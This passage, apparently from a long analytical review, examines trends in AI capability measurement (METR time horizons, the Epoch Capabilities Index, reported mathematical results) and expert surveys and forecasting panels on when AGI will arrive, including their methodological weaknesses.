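Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

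METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

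### The Epoch index and research mathematics

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As with IQ, the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the scale, so a ten-point gain may not represent the same improvement at the top as at the bottom. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

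The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to the AI Futures estimate. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both measures rely on tests that a computer can score, and if such tests exaggerate progress, both measures will too.

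Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The most striking recent results are in mathematics. At Astra's launch, OpenAI claimed that the model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of difficult problems, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions a problem that AI helped settle after 87 years. The date fits the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939.

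A much bigger claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In his November 2026 newsletter *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, but both are far easier than reading the proof. A result this famous needs independent confirmation, which a newsletter repeating the news does not provide.

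If the claim holds up, it will be very hard to argue that AI can only do short or routine work. It would be weaker evidence about other professions, since few of them have a tool like Lean that can immediately check whether an answer is right.

### Continuing the line from 16 hours

Suppose a model had a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours in mid-March 2026. Reaching a longer horizon of H hours would take log₂(H/16) doublings, which is about 3.4 for a full-time work month of 167 hours and about 7.0 for a work year of 2,000 hours. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the time from mid-March 2026 to each horizon, and so its date. The longest doubling time in the table, 207 days, is close to the seven months in the 2025 paper.

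| Doubling time | Horizon of a work month | Horizon of a work year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | February 2030 |

The starting point is much less certain than these dates suggest, because 16 hours is a lower bound at the edge of what the test can measure. If the true figure is 32 hours, every date moves one doubling time earlier. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at one doubling every four months.

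A time horizon of one work year would also fall well short of most definitions of AGI. It would mean that a model succeeded about half the time at self-contained computing projects that would take a newcomer a year. Forecasters who infer AGI from such a horizon have to assume that models will also become capable of other kinds of work.

### Trees and moons

Hubert Dreyfus called that sort of assumption the first-step fallacy: supposing that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that more work of the same kind will get there. He took the idea from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher who had come to doubt that computers would translate well without human help. In a 2012 article, Dreyfus credited his brother Stuart with comparing the fallacy to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon.

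The comparison to a monkey climbing a tree suited 1957, when Simon and Newell had a few small programs and no measured trend. METR's chart covers about a dozen doublings. In the version that Naam reproduces, the 80% horizon grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours with Mythos. Still, progress can be steady for a long time even if the method can't reach the goal. The objection is a good reason to ask whether the improvements that help AI with 16-hour coding tasks also help it with the rest of human work, but it does not establish that they don't, or how far current methods can go.

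The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists this fallacy first of four in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The second is assuming that whatever is easy or hard for people is likewise easy or hard for machines. METR comes close to assuming this when it measures difficulty by human time. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 post he discussed with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praises the care METR took over its tasks but calls the premise flawed. Experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write one payment-processing program. Counting the r's in "strawberry" takes a person a few seconds, yet language models were notorious for getting it wrong.

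METR can reply that, among its own tasks, models fail more often on those that take humans longer. The time humans take is therefore a usable scale for METR's tasks, though this doesn't establish it as a scale for all tasks. METR itself expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Mitchell's third fallacy is describing programs with words for human abilities and then taking those words literally. "Time horizon" is a mild example, which is why METR so often has to explain what the term does not mean. Her fourth is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, when much of it may depend on having a body. If she is right, machines may do badly at physical work and at anything else learned through bodily experience, but that is no reason to expect their progress in software engineering to slow.

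### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are so unlike real work that the chart shows almost nothing about automation. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper. A computer scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. He also objects that METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans come from a small and biased sample. METR says that its contractors are skilled but new to each project, so its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the job. It also accepts that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

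These objections lower estimates of what present models can do, but not necessarily of how fast models are improving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though time horizons differed widely between fields and the data were less reliable. If time horizons on real work are shorter than on the benchmark by a fixed factor, models will reach a given horizon on real work later. A factor of 33 would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate.

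Naam doubts that the factor is fixed. Using figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI, he calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

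OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) can also support a more optimistic reading. From March to October, its agents' success rate on research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit of METR's curve to these figures, using typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which suggests that the length of task the agents could complete reliably hardly increased.

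Two groups of tasks are too few for a firm estimate, and the 80% figures lie well outside the data. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may delegate different work as the models improve. If they now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the figures understate progress. The averages also combine very different results, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that serves models to users.

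### The 50% bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's headline figure requires a model to succeed only half the time, when unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. Under METR's formula, with h at 16 hours and β at 1, the horizon falls to 4 hours at 80% success, about 50 minutes at 95% and about 10 minutes at 99%. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time would get very little from a model with a headline horizon of two working days.

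METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar. If so, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours a little over two years later (6.6 doublings at the four-month rate). Requiring 99% reliability would then postpone the date without changing the slope. However, OpenAI's internal figures suggest that reliability on real tasks may be improving more slowly.

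Marcus also thinks that much of the recent gain came from adding tools to the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check results, rather than from making the models larger. That supports his view that LLMs alone are not enough. But it doesn't weaken forecasts of what the whole system will do, and it could even strengthen them if there are more such tools to add.

### Running out of feedback and compute

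Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best when a computer can check the result. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. The trend in METR's original chart could therefore keep rising while abilities it does not measure fail to improve.

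Limits on computing power could also slow the trend. Part of the rapid progress since 2024 came from developers devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. Once that share is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning cannot keep growing faster than the total. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months until March 2027, when it would be 128 hours, and then doubles every 207 days, it would reach a work-year in June 2029 instead of July 2028.

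Agents are getting expensive as well. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that rate would raise the cost to nearly $800,000 a day for each researcher, so this trend, at least, cannot continue. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon," the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people need about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Above its horizon, each model achieved less than people did for the same money, although METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

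### The forecasters' case for acceleration

Some forecasters expect the trend to bend upwards because they think AI systems will speed up the research that improves them. The AI Futures Project built its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* around this feedback. According to Naam, the scenario's fast version implied that, on METR's scale, AI would complete tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027.

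A small acceleration has a large effect. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take about 21 months instead of 28, and the work-year horizon arrives in December 2027. The rule must fail at some point, because it gives infinitely many doublings within 40 months. METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind.

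More recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this puts Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

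The most important step is METR's judgment about why progress sped up, which outsiders cannot check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, and he notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Anthropic's employees also reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, but the index rose only about twice as fast. Either the employees overestimate how much the model helps, or other parts of research, such as waiting for experiments to finish, limit overall progress.

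### Where the philosophical objections predict a bend

Searle, Ross and Feser do not predict that any of these trends will slow, and a model with a time horizon of a thousand years would not contradict their arguments. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem and the charge that people worship AGI also give no reason to expect a slowdown.

Van Rooij and colleagues imply that the trend will slow. If the computing power needed to learn human-like behaviour grows exponentially with the complexity n of the situation, then doubling the available computing power adds only a fixed amount to n. But nobody knows how n relates to the time a task takes a person. If a task twice as long adds only a fixed amount to n, the horizon can keep doubling as METR observes.

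Landgrebe and Smith expect a trained model to fail when conditions stop resembling its training data. Their argument suggests that success rates should drop in jobs that last for months while customers, colleagues and rules change. METR's original tasks would not reveal such a drop because they are self-contained. Researchers could look for one by giving agents long projects inside a working company and comparing their success when requirements stay the same and when they change halfway.

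Dreyfus and Larson would expect models to struggle when nobody has stated the problem clearly or listed the possible answers. A person designing a new test for AI has to notice what existing tests miss, which requires Dreyfus's sense of relevance and Larson's abduction. Both would have predicted the models' failure to produce a single useful evaluation for METR. But this is one result from one round of testing, and models can improve quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. If the models of 2027 still design nothing that METR's staff want to use, even though their coding horizon has grown several times over, that would be much better evidence for Dreyfus and Larson than any they had for their earlier predictions.

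Bender and Koller's argument implies a ceiling for systems that learn from text alone, but developers no longer train their leading models that way. Harnad, Fjelland and Mitchell would look for a slowdown in work that depends on a body. Self-driving is the closest to such work in METR's comparison, and the trend there was also upward. Catholic readers might argue from moral discernment that AI will fail at work such as advising a frightened patient's family. METR's main suite has no task of this kind, and no computer can score the advice, so a slowdown there would not show up on the time-horizon chart.

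## Expert surveys and forecasting panels on when AGI will arrive

Few forecasters rely on a single trend. Most also allow for work the trend leaves out, funding shortages and discoveries not yet made. Surveys collect such judgments from many people, most of whom are not company spokespeople. The answers range from "AGI already exists" to dates in the next century, and much of that spread comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

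### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of expert surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, from 2016. The project wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is based on performance, and it is demanding because it includes physical work and allows no exceptions. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

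Later surveys repeated the question almost unchanged. They also asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the latest survey results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the project emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the project removed some respondents it had invited by mistake. The 2042 figure is newly published, but the respondents answered before GPT-5 or Astra existed.

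AI Impacts calculates these dates from an average of respondents' forecasts, although people often call them medians. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The project fits a curve to each person's points, averages the curves, and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. If half the respondents gave an 80% chance by 2047 and the other half gave 20%, the result would be 2047, although no respondent gave a 50% chance by that year.

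The forecast date moved most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which fell on either side of ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts also expanded its pool from two venues to six in 2023, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that an aggregate can shift because different people are forecasting. The change in respondents probably doesn't explain the whole trend, since the date moved earlier again in 2024 with the same six venues. Over eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, which is 19 years more than the passage of time explains. The same post suggests that forecasters who can tell which way they will soon revise should revise now. By that standard, the 2016 respondents moved too slowly, though this doesn't show that the next revision will be in the same direction.

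### Every task and every occupation

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in AI Impacts' 2023 survey it was 69 years later. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the questions, so the gap can't be due to one group containing more sceptics.

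In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 774 people who answered the occupations question first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could replace. Finally, they gave a date for all occupations, considering what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job is likely to give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of typical ones. Picturing that job might make the answer more careful or base it too heavily on one unusual case.

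Taken literally, the two answers describe a strange future. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect several generations to pass after AI surpasses people at everything, while machines do AI research better and more cheaply than humans. More likely, few of them hold a settled belief that both questions measure.

In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts called its own headline biased because it left out the occupations question. A later AI Impacts analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines both questions from the 2023 survey and gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range summarizes the survey more fairly than 2047 alone.

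AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents to name the year for a given probability and others to give the probability for a given year. Answers in the second format tend to imply later dates, even though both formats ask for the same information.

Respondents can also ignore differences that ought to matter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that required machines to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is far easier than beating everyone at everything, yet the aggregate date was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. Summaries sometimes mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the 69-year gap but gives the "every task" question a different survey's definition, that of doing most professions as well as a typical human.

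### Whether researchers think current methods are enough

The most quoted survey on the sceptical side appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 475 people responded, 67% of them from universities and 19% from companies. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey did not include a question about when AGI would arrive.

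This supports Marcus's doubts about language models more than any argument from authority on the other side, but it's hard to tell what the respondents were rejecting. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* uses "scaling" to mean adding computing power and data. Developers have since also relied on reinforcement learning, tools and groups of cooperating agents. Respondents might disagree about whether these are current approaches scaled up or the new ideas they thought the field needed.

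Someone can also think that AGI requires a breakthrough and expect that breakthrough soon. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% must have said both that it needed one and that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

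The 22.3% who think AGI exists are 23 of the 103 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The survey is more recent than the AI Impacts and AAAI surveys, but it is too small to measure precisely any change in opinion among researchers.

### An 80% chance and a 40% chance

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also questions superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held between 20 April and 11 May.

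The Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they would first agree if they did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. This standard is stricter than one based on the average worker but, unlike the AI Impacts question, excludes physical work.

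The median expert gave an 80% chance. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, all assuming that it happens before 2100. To get the overall chance for each year, the conditional figure has to be multiplied by 0.8, following the rule for combining attainability with timing:

- by 2039, 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

By this calculation, experts give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance of arriving later or never, so a headline that they expect it by 2050 would be wrong. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the chance conditional on AGI ever arriving is 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which falls in the late 2050s under linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI ever arriving, but their conditional median was 2047, so they reach roughly 40% three years sooner.

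The calculation combines two medians as if one person had given both. If the panelists who were most certain about AGI also expected it earliest, the true median for 2050 could differ from 40%. The question is also about when most of the panel will agree, which may be later than when the technology arrives. A panelist who expected long arguments about whether a system had met the test would give a later year than the year she expected a system to meet it.

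*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between panelists accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each panelist's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. The median expert forecast that AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, so the median is a poor guide to what any particular expert believes.

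### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts, which the site scores once the outcome is known. As of 26 July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters collectively predicted that the first "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028, and about 1,900 predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

The weaker question requires one system to pass a typed Turing test, score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics sections of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Systems have met several of these requirements separately, so the 2028 forecast may partly reflect the time until someone tests one system on all of them. The stronger question's requirements include passing a two-hour Turing test with images and sound and assembling a model car. Assembling the car requires robotics, which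 the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes. A forecaster could therefore expect desk work to be automated in 2029 and still give a later date for the stronger Metaculus question.

Metaculus's dates are much earlier than those from AI Impacts or the Institute. Its users choose whether to take part, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to answer questions about it. The forecasts also change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the Metaculus estimate fell from 50 years away to five years away within four years. Metaculus at least updates as news arrives, whereas AI Impacts took more than 18 months to publish its latest survey. But 80,000 Hours compared five groups of forecasters and concluded that none was reliable enough to rule AGI by 2030 in or out.

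### Philosophers and religious believers

The main survey of philosophers covers whether machines could be conscious or understand language, but not when AGI will arrive. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take part in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 did. About 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some current AI systems were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. For future systems, 39% were in favour of that view, 27% were against it and 29% were neutral. 67% said that Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18% said that it does.

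Most philosophers thus side with Searle about the room, but many of them do not rule out a conscious machine, and neither did he.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a newer survey, did ask for dates, but for computer systems capable of subjective experience rather than for AGI. The respondents were 67 specialists in philosophy, AI research, forecasting and related fields, including Chalmers. The median estimates were 90% that such systems are possible in principle, 20% that someone would create one by 2030 and 65% that someone would by 2100. These figures are much more favourable than the PhilPapers ones, but presumably few people who study digital minds think the subject is empty.

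None of these surveys reports its AGI dates by respondents' religion. PhilPapers also asked philosophers about God, so one can compare theists' and atheists' views of machine consciousness, but it has no AGI dates. AI Impacts has published dates by region. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Religion might contribute to this gap, as Geraci suggests it does to Japanese attitudes to robots, but so might age, employer, or how people in different countries talk about technology. Researchers would have to ask respondents about their religion to separate these effects.

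### Who answers

Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the 2023 results because only 15% had responded and researchers who worry about AI might be more likely to take part.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The project also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate, but they made up only around a tenth of those contacted. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the usual rate and expected machine intelligence earlier, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. These checks make a large bias from known differences unlikely, though they can't rule out a bias from opinions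 that public profiles don't record.

The choice of whom to invite may matter more. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These researchers see unreleased models, but they also have shares and reputations at stake.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 but only recently posted as a preprint. The median estimate for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human, fell between 2040 and 2050. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited AI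 authors. The median was 2040 for the AGI group, 2048 for a group from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for the most cited authors. This ten-year gap is small compared with the 69-year gap that AI Impacts produced by changing the wording of its question.

Respondents also have little reason to think hard about a distant date. AI Impacts paid them about $50 whether or not they were right, and nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until then. The AI Impacts FAQ calls the forecasts rough estimates. Metaculus rewards accuracy, but on long-range questions the reward may also be decades away.

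### How the forecasts have done so far

Shorter-range predictions from the same surveys can already be tested. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 milestones besides high-level machine intelligence. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a hard American mathematics contest, around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on a recent Putnam paper. The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none did. Their forecasts were much too late for mathematics and too early for laundry, which matters for a definition that requires machines to do every task.

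The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has been too cautious about software. In spring 2026, when METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel predicted what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Experts also gave an 8-hour horizon an even chance of arriving by 2030. Getting there from 3 hours 6 minutes takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than six months at a rate of one doubling every four months. The experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply, or not have followed it closely.

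The panel may also have been too cautious about mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the AI-assisted proof reported in November 2026 survives checking, this will have happened 14 years before that date.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress. His result weakens the case for trusting the panel over the companies, since Murphy and colleagues found that most panel forecasts fell far short of AI leaders'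 predictions.

The comparison mainly covers capabilities over a short period of fast progress, which favours whoever predicted the most progress. Simon's optimism would also have looked justified in 1957, just after his program had proved its theorems. The panel's underestimates of benchmark results are a reason to suspect that its dates for AGI are too late, but we can't tell from this how much too late, because the AGI questions also depend on work that benchmarks leave out.

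### Room for "never"

Some surveys give respondents little room to say that AGI is impossible. AI Impacts fits curves to people's answers, and these curves all eventually rise towards 100%. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every task can give low probabilities or very distant years, but her curve will still rise towards 100%, so her doubt appears only as a later arrival date.

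Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never". Of their 170 respondents, 7 did so when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and 28 did so for 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their medians, so their median of 2075 for a 90% chance excludes the people who thought it would never get that high. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed Fellows of AAAI in 2016, he asked about superintelligence, which is more demanding than AGI. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter said "never". In the Cybernews survey, four people (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be built.

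None of these surveys includes a question about whether respondents have considered a particular impossibility argument and how likely they think it is to be sound. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from their panel, but they were looking for the reasons behind fast and slow forecasts. An AI researcher's forecast date doesn't show whether she rejected Landgrebe and Smith's argument after careful thought or never heard of it.

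If the median expert answering the Institute's question gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, she can't consistently give more than a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, unless she expects the panel to be fooled. That 20% also has to cover the chances that AGI arrives after 2100, that a war or a ban stops the research, and that the panel never agrees.
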